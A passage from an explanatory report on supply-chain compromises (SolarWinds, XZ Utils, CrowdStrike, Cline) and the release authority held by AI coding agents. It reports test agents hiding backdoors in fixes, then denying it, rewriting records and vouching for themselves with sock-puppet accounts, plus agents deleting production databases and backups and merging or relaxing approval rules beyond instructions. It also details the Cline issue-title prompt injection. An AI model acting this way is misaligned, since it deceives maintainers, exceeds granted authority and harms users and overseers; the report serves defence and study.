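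Agencies with signs of further intrusion had much more to do. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021), published on May 14, set out three phases: find out how far the intruders had got, remove them, and confirm that they had gone. To remove them, an agency had to disconnect its network from the internet for three to five days.

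During those days, staff had to reset the directory's master credential twice, erase and reinstall every machine the intruders had altered, and change the passwords of all accounts, including those for network equipment. They also had to separate the agency's cloud services from its own network, remove any credentials and trust settings they could not account for, and cancel all existing tokens. CISA insisted on completing the steps in order. It also told agencies to plan the work outside their own systems, because the intruders had targeted the mailboxes of the staff who would be evicting them.

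CISA warned that fixing individual servers or accounts would probably not be enough. Intruders can use one kind of access to restore another. If an agency removes Orion and changes every password but keeps the key that signs its tokens, the intruder can forge an administrator's token and create a new account. If the agency replaces the key but overlooks one powerful credential on a cloud program, the intruder may be able to use that credential to grant further access. Because the intruders had used valid accounts, defenders could not rely on the records to identify hostile activity.

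If intruders had compromised administrator credentials or forged tokens, CISA wanted the organisation to treat its whole identity system as compromised and rebuild it. In many cases, CISA thought it safest to rebuild the entire network. Going offline first kept the intruders from adding new access while the organisation removed the old.

The agencies could do all this because they still controlled their own administrator accounts. The intruders could have deleted those accounts, which would have fully met the second condition for lock-in, but doing so would have revealed them at once. An intruder who depends on secrecy has to leave the owners with working access, which they can then use to rebuild, while one that no longer needs to hide can lock them out, as in the example of the thousand machines. Even if locked out, the federal agencies could have reinstalled their machines by hand, so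 recovery would have taken longer and cost more, but they probably would not have lost control permanently.

Even the recovery that agencies did face was slow. CISA gave them until July 16, 2021, seven months after its order to disconnect Orion, or until 90 days after they discovered an intrusion, whichever was later. Restricting administrators' privileges would take another 60 days after a network went back online. Each agency then had to report any unfinished work and the risk it thought remained, and keep watching for the intruders' return, because they had shown what CISA called "extreme patience".

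## XZ Utils and the contributor who became a maintainer (2021–2024)

The maintainer of XZ Utils, a small open-source project, gave an outsider the power to publish releases, whereas the intruders at SolarWinds had to break in. The outsider, who used the name Jia Tan, had spent more than a year doing useful work for the project. In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a backdoor that could have given its makers control of Linux machines around the world. Nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind the name.

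XZ Utils compresses files, and its library, liblzma, lets other programs do the same. Lasse Collin designed the file format with some help between 2005 and 2008, and by 2021 he was running the project as an unpaid hobby.

### How Jia Tan gained release authority

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs the campaign from public emails and code records. Jia Tan's first contribution, on October 29, 2021, was a settings file for text editors. More patches followed, which Cox considers harmless even in retrospect. Collin merged the first of them in February 2022.

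That April an account called Jigar Kumar began to complain that Jia Tan's patches were waiting too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. In May another account, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for being slow. In June he explained that long-term mental health problems had limited how much he could care for the project. Ens replied that he was sorry to hear it, but Collin should know his limits and hand the project on. Kumar asked why Jia Tan could not commit changes directly. On June 29 Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already."

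Kumar and Ens were probably fakes. Their email addresses appear almost nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Over the next year and a half, Jia Tan acquired these powers:

| Date | What Jia Tan could do |
|---|---|
| November 30, 2022 | Receive bug reports, at an address shared with Collin |
| December 30, 2022 (at the latest) | Change the source code directly |
| March 18, 2023 | Build and publish releases |
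| March 20, 2023 | Receive alerts from Google's automated bug-finding service |
| January 19, 2024 | Control the project's web page |

Jia Tan became a maintainer of XZ without stealing a password or forging a token. An audit of the project's permissions would have found an overworked owner appointing a willing helper, which is how many open-source projects survive. The change to access control came before the tampered update, the reverse of the order at SolarWinds' customers, and it was legitimate in form. Jia Tan held release authority for eleven months before abusing it, and by that time was also receiving many of the warnings about defects in XZ.

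### What the 2024 releases contained

XZ's maintainers published the source code and its full history in a repository. For each new version, a maintainer also packed the code into a release archive and added scripts that made it easier to build. Linux distributions (organisations such as Debian and Fedora that assemble an operating system from thousands of components) commonly built XZ from the archive. They expected it to contain some files that the repository did not.

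Jia Tan split the backdoor between the repository and the release archive. On February 23, 2024, the account added the hidden program to the repository, disguised as compressed test files. The project already had many such files, some of them damaged on purpose, and a reviewer could not read them as source code. The new files did nothing by themselves. The next day, Jia Tan published version 5.6.0, whose archive contained an altered build script that was not in the repository. When a distribution built XZ as a Debian or RPM package (Fedora uses the RPM format), the script extracted the hidden program from the test files and inserted it into liblzma.

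Anyone who compiled XZ from the repository got a library without the backdoor. As with Orion, the code people could review differed from the code that went into the product. Comparing independent builds of the same Debian package would not have exposed the difference, because all of them would have contained the backdoor. The signatures were also genuine. According to Collin's *XZ Utils backdoor*, Jia Tan created and signed the archives of both 5.6.0 and 5.6.1.

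The target was OpenSSH, the program administrators usually use to log in to and control remote Linux servers. OpenSSH does not itself use XZ, but Debian and several other distributions modify it to report to systemd, the software that starts and supervises services on most Linux machines. The modified login server loads a systemd library, which in turn loaded liblzma. A library's code runs with the privileges of the program that loads it, so a flaw in liblzma could compromise the login server.

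Once loaded, the backdoor replaced a function that the server uses to check a user's key. Ordinary logins still worked, but anyone with the attackers' secret key could run any command without logging in, and could have used this access to add accounts or replace trust anchors. Arch Linux and Gentoo also used the tampered archive, but the backdoor could not reach their login servers because neither distribution modifies OpenSSH in this way or builds the Debian or RPM packages that the script looked for.

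### A half-second delay

Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident. On machines running Debian's development version, he noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processing power and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that a failed login took 0.3 seconds with the old library and 0.8 seconds with the new one. He first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's package, then found that the backdoor came from the project's own archives. He had made the discovery by March 27, told Debian and other distributors privately on March 28, and published it on March 29.

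The backdoor had therefore been public for at most 32 days when Freund found it. Its makers had taken 848 days, from the first patch to version 5.6.0, to get into a position to publish it. Jia Tan had been able to change the code directly for about fifteen months before anyone recognised the danger.

In those 32 days the new versions reached Debian's unstable and testing branches, Fedora's development branch and the beta of Fedora 40, along with fast-moving distributions such as Arch and Kali. Few of these were the stable systems that companies run on their servers. To get the new versions into stable systems, the Jia Tan account emailed a Fedora developer about updating XZ in Fedora 40, and on March 28, the day of Freund's private warning, it asked Ubuntu to adopt 5.6.1. Ubuntu was preparing version 24.04, a long-term release due in April, so the new versions were probably only weeks from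 reaching stable systems.

The Intercept (2024) fairly credits Freund with averting "a large-scale security catastrophe." On February 29 a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma, which would have cut the backdoor's route to the login server, and the systemd project accepted the change on March 5. Cox relays a suspicion that advance notice of this plan made the attackers hurry. Haste might explain the faults in 5.6.0, which Jia Tan tried to cover up with a false explanation and then a revised backdoor in 5.6.1. The backdoor Freund caught was slow and buggy, and a better one might have lasted much longer, so the 32 days are a poor guide to how quickly anyone would find the next.

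### Recovery, and the case for open source

Debian went back to version 5.4.5 on the day of Freund's private warning. It labelled the package "5.6.1+really5.4.5" so that machines would treat the older code as an upgrade. Debian also stopped its package builds and rebuilt the build machines from its stable version. Ubuntu postponed its beta by a week and recompiled every package in the release. Red Hat, which sponsors Fedora, reinstalled all of its own machines running the affected versions.

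Collin could also take his project back because he alone controlled its original website and a separate code server. Jia Tan had access only to what the project kept on GitHub, the code-hosting service. Collin deleted the web address that pointed to Jia Tan's page and moved the project back to the original website. GitHub had suspended both their accounts, but it restored Collin's on April 2, and he published a clean version on May 29.

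Debian rolled back to version 5.4.5, which Jia Tan had also built. Collin had last built a release, 5.4.1, in January 2023. Version 5.4.5 was safe only because the attackers had not yet put anything in it. Someone who holds release authority for years can tamper with the older versions that people would fall back on. Collin reviewed the project's code changes, and he began publishing his notes in mid-April and finished them on the day of the clean release.

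Red Hat argues that the episode ultimately showed the strength of open source, and the comparison with SolarWinds supports this. The Orion backdoor went unnoticed for 263 days after signing, and FireEye had to decompile the code to find it. In XZ's case, Freund could open the archive, compare it with the repository and post his findings where other experts could immediately build on them. One had already extracted the hidden program for him, and another had written a script to detect vulnerable machines. Each distributor could then withdraw the library without waiting for Collin or Jia Tan.

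Openness sped up the investigation but did not raise the initial suspicion. The archive had been available to everyone for a month before Freund discovered the backdoor. Red Hat's systems were showing errors in the backdoor's code by March 4, but Jia Tan's misleading fix was, in Cox's view, effective. Before Freund's discovery, distributors helped mainly by delaying wide release, since they try new versions on volunteers and developers first. Jia Tan tried to shorten that delay through requests to Fedora and Ubuntu.

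### AI agents that contribute code

The XZ campaign took years of skilled, patient work to capture one small project. AI agents can now do much of that kind of work. *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026) describes how a maintainer of modules for the Perl programming language used AI to produce 575 pull requests, or proposed code changes, and 58 releases. The maintainer reviewed every change, and the work fixed security holes and memory leaks. But even eight hours of review a day, with no days off, would have allowed only about 18 minutes for each pull request. An attacker with similar tools could help hundreds of tired maintainers at once and wait for any of them to offer to share control.

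Some AI agents already try to build reputations as open source contributors. In February 2026, one calling itself Kai Gritun emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains a database program called PouchDB. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that the agent openly identified itself as an AI, cited at least six accepted contributions to another project, and asked to work on important ones. Lawson's employer, the security company Socket, called this "reputation farming" and warned that it could enable supply chain attacks. The case shows an agent accumulating credentials but is not evidence of an attack.

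For about seven weeks from April 7, 2026, an AI agent used a Fedora contributor's account to reassign and close bug reports and to send patches to several projects. Adam Williamson, who works on testing Fedora, wrote on the Fedora mailing list that its replies to objections had "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix." Two of its changes went out on May 26 in a new version of Anaconda, Fedora's installer, and the developers reversed them two days later. The account's owner said somebody had stolen his credentials. Another participant thought one of the fixes addressed a problem that the AI had made up, so this looks more like persistent bad work than sabotage. Still, the agent wore down a reviewer much as Kumar and Ens had worn down Collin.

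A deliberate attempt followed in July, during a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's AI agents were attacking simulated company networks but had access to the real internet. One agent, using Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, wrongly concluded that a stranger's open-source program was connected to the exercise. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the agent planned to backdoor the program and wait for an automatic update to carry the code into the test network. It offered the maintainer a working bug fix with malicious code hidden inside. When a bystander, whom SC Media names as Sinan Can Demir, warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, rewrote the record of its changes and used a second account to vouch for itself. The attempt lasted 34 hours, and the maintainer refused the change.

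AISI had switched off the providers' safeguards against hacking, and its technical report, as quoted by Willison, does not establish how far the model understood that it was dealing with real people. Like the XZ attackers, the agent used a genuine fix and a fake supporter, but it had not spent any time earning trust. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in later AISI tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did try to earn trust, sending legitimate contributions before malicious ones. Other AI models simulated the results of all its actions, so the tests show that a model can arrive at the XZ strategy, but not that the strategy would succeed with real maintainers. None of these agents became a maintainer, though an agent that already has pipeline permissions, like the one at Cline, would not need to.

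### What projects' AI policies can stop

Most projects with a policy on AI contributions allow them. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, cites a site that was tracking 221 large or widely used projects in November 2026. Only 24 banned AI-generated contributions, and most of the others accepted AI-assisted work on conditions such as disclosure or human review. Disclosure rules work on agents like Kai Gritun, which disclosed that it was an AI, but they don't stop an agent that poses as a human user, as the AISI agent did.

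Other measures try to make sure that a person is involved. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* passes on a suggestion from the AutoGPT project to require a signed contributor agreement, because signing means logging in through a browser, which agents currently do badly. This barrier may not last long. The AISI agent failed GitHub's test for human users when it tried to register an account, but was not given the test after it changed its network connection. The requirement also would not stop a human attacker, who could sign the agreement.

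Chiang argues that such limits reduce the number of poor submissions but do not settle whom to trust, since the XZ backdoor came from an account the project already trusted. Since June 2026, GitHub has let maintainers cap how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once, and since October it has let them automatically exempt accounts that are old enough or have had enough changes accepted. Jia Tan would have qualified for the exemption long before publishing the backdoor.

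## CrowdStrike's faulty update and recovery by hand (2024)

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike, the security company that had helped SolarWinds investigate its break-in, sent customers a faulty file that crashed millions of Windows computers. Nobody had attacked the company. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, large hospitals could not open patient records, and some factories and ports briefly shut down (Tully, Rao and colleagues, *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, 2025). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Geller (2026), a reporter for Cybersecurity Dive, puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion.

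CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then many machines could no longer start, and people had to repair them by hand. Conditions for recovery were otherwise close to ideal, because the company wanted to help and knew exactly what had gone wrong.

### A security program in the core of Windows

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that monitors other software on a machine for behavior typical of an attack and can block it. Part of the sensor is a kernel driver, a component that runs in the core of the operating system, or kernel, which has complete control over the machine. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security vendors use kernel drivers. A kernel driver can see activity across the whole system and load early enough to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs. It may also handle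 heavy network traffic faster.

Kernel drivers are also hard to tamper with. Security vendors want their products to keep running even when an intruder has administrator privileges. The same protection could hinder a legitimate administrator trying to remove a product after its updates had come under hostile control.

The drawback of running in the kernel is that a failure there can stop the whole machine, whereas Windows can close an ordinary program that fails and carry on. Many companies besides CrowdStrike run software in the kernel. *Bob and Alice in Kernel Land Part 2*, a count of Windows kernel drivers, found 637 vendors with drivers for protecting individual machines.

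### Twenty values for twenty-one fields

CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. It releases new versions of the sensor, which contain new program code, and between versions it sends out small files, called Rapid Response Content, that specify what behaviour the existing code should look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) stresses that these files are configuration data, not code. But code in the kernel reads them, so a bad file can still crash the machine.

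The fault began with sensor version 7.11, released on February 28, 2024. It added detection of attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the new feature's definition had 21 fields to compare with activity on the machine, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

The mismatch was on customers' machines for up to 142 days before it did any harm. CrowdStrike's test files and the first four files it released for the feature, between March 5 and April 24, all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value. On July 19, CrowdStrike released a file with a specific pattern in that field. Its automatic checker approved the file because the checker was also built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. When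 the sensor tried to read the 21st value, it read past the end of its list into invalid memory and crashed Windows.

### Why withdrawing the file was not enough

CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it with a good version at 05:27. The faulty version reached only machines that were online during those 78 minutes and running version 7.11 or later. Based on Microsoft's estimate, it reached an average of about 109,000 machines a minute.

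The replacement protected every machine that had not yet received the bad file, but machines that had crashed still had that file on disk. Falcon's driver loads early when Windows starts, so a machine could read the bad file and crash again before it had connected to the internet and downloaded the good version. Some machines did download it in time. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart on a wired network, which connects much faster than Wi-Fi. On July 23 the company also added the bad file to its online list of known threats, which could rescue some machines that were still restarting repeatedly, if their connection was good.

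The update pipeline could not repair the remaining machines. Someone had to start each one in safe mode, which loads Windows with only essential drivers, delete the faulty file and restart.

### Repairing machines one at a time

*Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports 8,647 crashes among the roughly 14,500 workstations and other user devices at ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina. The first reports came in at 1:30 a.m. local time, three minutes after CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file, and by 4:45 the technical staff knew the cause. They asked employees to restart their machines twice, which fixed most of them. Another 729 needed a technician. Staff went from ward to ward and put sticky notes on machines that someone had already reported. Where safe mode failed, they started the machine from a USB stick carrying a different operating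 system and deleted the faulty file. The hospitals closed their last command centre after about 30 hours.

Tully and colleagues write that the repair required direct manual access to every affected machine. At ECU Health, however, only about one crash in twelve needed a technician. If that share held for all 8.5 million machines, technicians would have had to repair about 700,000. At half an hour each, that is 350,000 hours, or roughly 175 person-years. An estimate based on one hospital group is weak, but it helps explain how the world recovered in days. CrowdStrike has tens of thousands of customers, and most could have their own staff make repairs at the same time.

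About 700 of ECU Health's servers load a fresh copy of a standard system at each restart and discard any changes made since the last one. The standard copy serves as a simple protected recovery image. Roughly a third of these servers had crashed, and they needed only a restart to work again once the good file was available.

Disk encryption made recovery harder on some machines. BitLocker, the encryption built into Windows, can require a long recovery key before anyone can change files on a machine that will not start normally. According to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*, some organisations did not have their keys ready. At least one administrator reported that the keys were in a service he could not log in to because the crash had also taken down the company's directory. Administrators eventually found ways around some of these locks. Still, a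 company that stores its recovery keys on the machines they are meant to rescue has no independent way to recover. Directions on Microsoft (2024), an analyst firm, faulted Microsoft for offering too little help recovering encrypted machines and noted that the next version of Windows would encrypt more machines by default.

Cloud servers could be easier to repair than physical machines, even though administrators had no physical access to them. An administrator could detach the crashed server's virtual disk, attach it to a healthy server, delete the faulty file and put the disk back. This worked because the cloud provider's controls do not depend on the crashed server's operating system.

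Criminals took advantage of the confusion by distributing malware disguised as a recovery manual and as a Falcon update. ECU Health warned its staff about scammers posing as technicians. Because the normal update channel was broken, people had to accept fixes from elsewhere, and they had no routine way to tell which were genuine.

CrowdStrike reported that the number of Windows sensors online had returned to more than 97% of its pre-update level by July 24 and about 99% by July 29, which is within the normal weekly variation. These figures slightly overstate the recovery because they include machines that never crashed. All 8.5 million affected machines ran the sensor, so each missing percentage point represents at least 85,000 machines.

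Tully and colleagues measured the effects independently by scanning hospitals' internet services. They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. About 58% of the services recovered within six hours, while about 8% were out for more than two days. Such scans cannot detect bedside workstations, so they probably miss some of the slowest repairs.

### How staged rollout works, and why this file skipped it

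In a staged rollout, a publisher sends an update to progressively larger groups of machines, or rings. Engineers call the first group the canary, and it may consist of the publisher's own computers or those of volunteers. After updating each group, the publisher waits for a set time and watches for crashes, slow performance and false alarms. It moves on to the next ring if the results look normal, and otherwise stops and restores the previous version.

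If CrowdStrike had first sent the July 19 file to one in a thousand of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 8,500 machines would have received it. The company would have noticed that their sensors had stopped reporting, and the other 8.49 million machines would never have downloaded the file.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither safeguard applied to Rapid Response Content, which the company designed to counter new attacks quickly. Releasing it in stages would have delayed the latest protection for most customers. CrowdStrike also trusted its automatic checker and was reassured that four earlier files had worked. Customers on older versions of the sensor therefore received the faulty file at the same time as everyone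 else, if their version was 7.11 or later.

After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing these files in stages, with a wait between stages, and let customers decide when and where to install them. It also made the sensor check the length of its list before reading from it, and hired two outside companies to review the code. At a meeting in September 2024, Microsoft told other security vendors how it releases its own updates gradually and can pause or reverse them, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft plans to move security software out of the Windows kernel*. It later said it would require those vendors to release their updates gradually too.

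### Moving security products out of the kernel

Staging limits how many machines a bad update reaches, and Microsoft has also tried to limit the damage it can do to each one. In July 2024 it recommended that vendors keep only a small component in the kernel, to collect data and enforce decisions, and read their update files in an ordinary program that Windows can restart. With that design, the July 19 file would probably have crashed Falcon but left Windows running.

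The harder project was to let security products work without their own kernel code. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a test version for selected vendors, starting in July 2025. In March 2026, Geller reported that customers might wait years for results. Experts told him that a security program outside the kernel would be slower, easier for malware to disable, and able to detect malicious programs only after they had started.

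Microsoft released the new platform for Windows 11 on November 17, 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, security products can use it to block suspicious activity as well as observe it, which answers part of the experts' objection. Windows also has a way to recover if a security product or one of its rules causes problems during start-up, when so many machines got stuck in 2024. CrowdStrike plans to support the platform in Falcon in early 2027, but its innovation chief, Alex Ionescu, said it would "augment the kernel-level protection" customers already have. As long as vendors keep their own kernel drivers, a faulty update can still stop a machine from starting.

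The platform also does not change who has the authority to release updates. A vendor whose product can block programs on millions of machines could still block the wrong ones on all of them at once, by mistake or on purpose.

### Changes built to stay quiet

Staged rollout would very likely have caught the July 19 file, because affected machines crashed almost immediately. But it had already missed the underlying fault, a mismatch in version 7.11. That version went through CrowdStrike's full staged release, and the mismatch caused no problems until a later file triggered it.

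That was an accident, but an attacker can do the same thing deliberately. The Orion backdoor stayed dormant for up to two weeks, which could have outlasted any ring that waited only hours or days. A hostile update could also stay dormant until a fixed date, after it had passed every ring. A cooldown, which delays installing a new version until it has been public for a set time, also fails if nobody finds the problem during the delay. Early groups can still notice a hidden change through a side effect, as when slow logins exposed the XZ backdoor.

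A person or AI system with release authority may be able to weaken a staged rollout by shortening the waiting times, ignoring the warnings or sending an update to every ring at once, unless customers or a separate group of people control those settings.

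## Cline and the authority AI agents hold in release pipelines (2026)

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with more than five million installations. In February 2026 someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline on npm. The thief probably got the credential through an AI agent that Cline's maintainers had set up to answer bug reports. The agent had no permission to publish.

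### From a bug report to the release credentials

*Clinejection*, by Adnan Khan, dates the flaw to December 21, 2025, when the maintainers added an agent running Anthropic's Claude to sort issues, the public reports that anyone with a GitHub account can file. Each new issue started the agent automatically. The agent's instructions included the issue's title, and the agent could run commands on the machine where it worked.

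A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it may follow a command hidden in the material. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Khan, who discovered the flaw, tested it on a copy of Cline's repository with an issue title that told the agent to install some software first. The agent installed it every time, and the installation ran Khan's code immediately, before the agent could inspect it.

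This alone would not have let an attacker publish a release, because the maintainers had restricted the agent's access to the repository and kept the release credentials out of its workflow. But workflows on a project's main branch share a GitHub cache, which stores downloaded components to save time on later runs. Cline's nightly release workflow, which published test versions, used the same cache. An attacker who controlled the triage agent could leave altered components there, and the release workflow would load and run them with access to its publishing credentials.

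Those credentials also worked for Cline's production releases. The two stores that carry its editor extension tie a credential to the publisher rather than to a single product, and on npm the test and production versions shared one package. A list of the agent's permissions would have shown no release authority. Other projects may have made similar mistakes. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) treats the flaw as one of a general class and examines 1,033 AI-assisted components for GitHub workflows to trace how outsiders' text can reach an agent.

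### The token that stayed valid

Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026. He also contacted Cline's security address, a developer and the chief executive, but received only what looked like an automatic ticket number. He published his findings on February 9. Cline fixed the flaw within 30 minutes, according to *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) by Snyk, a security company that works with Cline. Cline removed the triage workflow, stopped its release workflows from using the cache and began replacing its publishing credentials.

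The next day an anonymous emailer told Khan that they had working credentials for Cline's npm package and for one of the extension stores. Khan passed this on to Cline, which answered on February 11 that it had replaced everything and that all earlier tokens were "revoked and no longer valid."

Cline later told Khan that it had deleted the wrong npm token on February 9, so the exposed one still worked. On February 17, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, somebody used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Cline's statement in the GitHub Advisory Database, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), says the only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source AI agent. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., marked the bad one as deprecated seven minutes later and revoked the right token that day. *Cline Supply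 Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that people and automated systems downloaded the bad version about 4,000 times over those eight hours. The attack did not affect Cline's editor extension.

Nobody has publicly proved how the thief got the token. Khan found odd failures in Cline's nightly releases between January 31 and February 3 that matched traces left by his own published tool for this kind of attack. He considers the triage agent the most obvious way in, but could not confirm that the attacker used it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the attacker "reportedly" exploited the agent. Cline has admitted, however, that it failed to revoke the token.

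Cline's advisory rates the incident as low severity because OpenClaw is not malicious. Likhith, who works for the security company StepSecurity, considers it dangerous to install without consent. OpenClaw has broad access to the machine, runs in the background and starts again after a reboot. It also stays when the user updates or removes Cline, so Cline had to tell users to look for it and uninstall it themselves. A bad release that is current for only eight hours can give other software access that lasts much longer.

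StepSecurity's monitoring flagged version 2.3.0 14 minutes after publication, whereas the Orion backdoor took 263 days to detect. The release came from an ordinary user account instead of Cline's automated workflow, and it lacked the provenance attestation that earlier versions carried. But it remained the current version for almost eight more hours. A two-day cooldown on installing new releases would have kept it off users' machines.

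Likhith says that all Cline's earlier legitimate releases had used trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a release because it comes from a recognised GitHub workflow. In its advisory, Cline describes trusted publishing as a change it made after the attack. If Likhith is right, the safer method gave no protection because npm still accepted the old token.

### The data plane and the control plane

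Cline's agent had much more power than its job required. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) uses two terms from computer networking to distinguish the kinds of authority an agent can have. An agent has data-plane authority if it can do work within a run of the pipeline, such as writing a patch or rerunning a failed test. It has control-plane authority if it can change the rules: the pipeline's configuration, the policy for deploying new versions, or the approvals a change needs.

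The distinction matters because an agent can use control-plane authority to obtain more authority. If it can remove the approval requirement, it can accept its own patches, which in many projects amounts to release authority.

Barnes and colleagues concluded in May 2026 that agents work under "bounded autonomy". Agents repaired builds and proposed changes, people decided whether to merge them, and no system they examined let an agent change the control plane without human approval. They compared research prototypes with the public documentation of commercial products, using representative examples rather than a systematic review. Safety depended almost entirely on the permissions and reviews around the agents. None of the systems had formally verified agent behaviour or safety limits independent of those controls.

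Vendors' documentation is reasonable evidence of how they intend people to use their products, but weaker evidence of what agents can actually do. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that it may be incomplete or shaped by marketing. Cline's triage agent was designed as a data-plane agent, but a shared cache still connected it to the release credentials. Barnes and colleagues also worry about gradual escalation, in which a team lets an agent write patches, then edit workflows, then adjust deployment thresholds. Each step may seem justified, but together they can move control of releases from people to the agent.

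### How often agents change the pipeline

A pipeline's rules are often stored in files alongside the program's source code, so an agent can propose changes to them the same way it proposes a bug fix. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) measured how often five coding agents did this in public pull requests collected up to October 2025. Pipeline files made up about 1.1% of the 711,923 file changes. (The study's abstract gives 3.25%, but that counts every file in YAML, a format also used for many other settings.) About one in fourteen pull requests (2,383 of 33,580) changed a pipeline file.

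Projects merged 67.8% of the agents' pull requests that changed pipeline files and 71.8% of the others. Merge rates differed much more between agents. Among pull requests that didn't change pipeline files, projects merged 83% of those from OpenAI's Codex and 41% of those from GitHub's Copilot. Automated builds succeeded about equally often whether or not the agent had changed the pipeline. This is good evidence that agents can write working configuration, but it doesn't show that the configuration is safe, because a build will also succeed after a security check is removed.

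Agents also edit infrastructure code, the files that describe an organisation's servers and networks. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) reports that projects merged 87.4% of pull requests with undisclosed agent involvement, compared with 78.9% of human ones. Within the same repository, however, projects were about four percentage points less likely to merge the agents' changes than human ones. The higher overall rate therefore seems to reflect which projects use agents rather than a preference for agents' work.

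Agents rarely appeared to merge changes themselves. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) followed 29,585 pull requests, nearly all from 2025, and found only 54 that an automated account had merged. A person had reviewed 33 of those first. But people did not always check much before merging changes themselves. About three quarters of the pull requests made with OpenAI's tools went through without a recorded review.

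By October 2026, agents were also running inside the pipelines. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) searched almost 197,000 active GitHub repositories and found 6,345 (about 3%) whose automated workflows had used a coding agent at some point. The share was 7.9% among repositories less than a year old. Most of the 9,265 current workflows that used an agent had it review changes or sort issues, and only 5.7% had it write code.

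These are modest jobs, but Cline's agent had one of them, sorting issues. Of the workflows that an issue or comment can start, 85% restricted who could trigger them, but Cline's did not. Only 19% explicitly stated what their access token was allowed to do. Ogenrwot and colleagues read these settings from the workflow files and did not observe the agents running, so a project may have had protections they could not see.

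### Deleting production systems with valid permissions

An agent with the right access can do serious damage even without an attacker. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours, according to Financial Times sources cited by The Decoder.

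Kiro normally needed two people to approve its changes, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*. But this time it had the permissions of the engineer running it, which were broader than expected. The Standard reported that Amazon told Reuters the cause was "misconfigured access controls—not AI". The access controls were clearly at fault, but the agent also chose a destructive way to do its task. If the two-approval rule had been enforced for the engineer's account too, someone would have had the chance to object.

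In April 2026, an agent in Cursor, an AI coding tool, wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) identifies the company as PocketOS and reports that the agent used a key it had found in the code it was scanning. The agent also deleted the backups, which were not an independent means of recovery because the same key could delete them.

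Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells products to prevent such damage. Nobody can turn its count into a rate without knowing how many agents were in use. The cases that reach the news are also the conspicuous ones. People notice a missing database at once, but an agent with the same permissions could add an account or weaken a rule without interrupting anything.

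### Approvals from a human account

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes in unusual detail how agents with such permissions worked at Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers. Manji, the company's technical lead, ran many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through his own GitHub account, which could approve and merge changes and alter the rules for approval. Agents were involved in 657 of the 786 pull requests the company merged between July 21 and October 16, 2026.

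From October 3, all 263 merges into the main branch, excluding automatic dependency updates, had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Most of those changes also showed signs that an agent had helped write them. Manji had made some of the approval decisions himself and left others to the agents, but he kept no record of which, and GitHub's records attribute all of the approvals to him.

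The agents had also used Manji's account to change the rules that govern merges. On September 29, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. Over the next two days, during a declared security emergency, scripts repeatedly switched off enforcement for individual merges. Manji describes these as deliberate exceptions, so they are not evidence of agents seizing control. But in August, an agent he had told only to do research had merged two pull requests. He later wrote 45 standing corrections for his agents, 35 of which were only instructions.

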